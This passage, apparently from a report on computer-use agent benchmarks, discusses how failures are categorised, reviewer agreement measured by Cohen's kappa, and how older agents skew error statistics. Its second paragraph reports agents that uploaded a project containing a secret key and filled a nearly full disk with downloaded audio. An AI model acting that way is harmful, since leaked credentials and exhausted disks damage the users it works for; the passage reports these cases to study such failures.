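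One study classifies forgetting the total as an execution error, and another classifies it as a memory error. It could also count as a planning error, since a careful agent would have written the total down. Dong and colleagues found only two failures from lost information, but most of their runs were short. On the long tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, lost and outdated information is one of the main problems. *OSWorld 2.0* lists five kinds of failure: missing information, acting too late, not knowing the field, not verifying, and losing track over time. Only acting too late belongs mainly to one of the three abilities.

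Some harmful behaviour doesn't fit any of these categories. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent uploaded a software project but included a file with a secret key. Another noticed that the computer had only about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. Both agents could see the relevant facts and carried out their plans, but they failed to consider the side effects. A benchmark that checks only whether the task is done would miss this kind of failure.

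Even with fixed categories, reviewers disagree about causes. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the two AI judges reached 0.71 on whether a failure was real but only 0.41 on its cause.

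The two groups of people gave the same label to 85.6% of the 104 runs they reviewed, but their kappa was 0.59 because one label applied to most runs and they would have agreed on about 65% by chance. Between people and models, kappa was only 0.19 to 0.32. These figures are lower than they would be for typical runs, because the 104 included every case on which the models had disagreed. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts on whether a failure was real, and Claude changed 13.

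The agents' ages may matter even more than the labels. The web runs in the audit come from a collection published in 2025, Xue and colleagues studied a model with 8 billion parameters, and the office study used models from late 2026. In *EgoUseBench*, for example, the seventh model, the small UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 2025, failed almost every task, and all 598 of its labelled failures were errors in operating the website. Such errors are the most common kind in the benchmark, at 51% of its 1,263 labelled failures, but they make up only 8% when UI-TARS is excluded.
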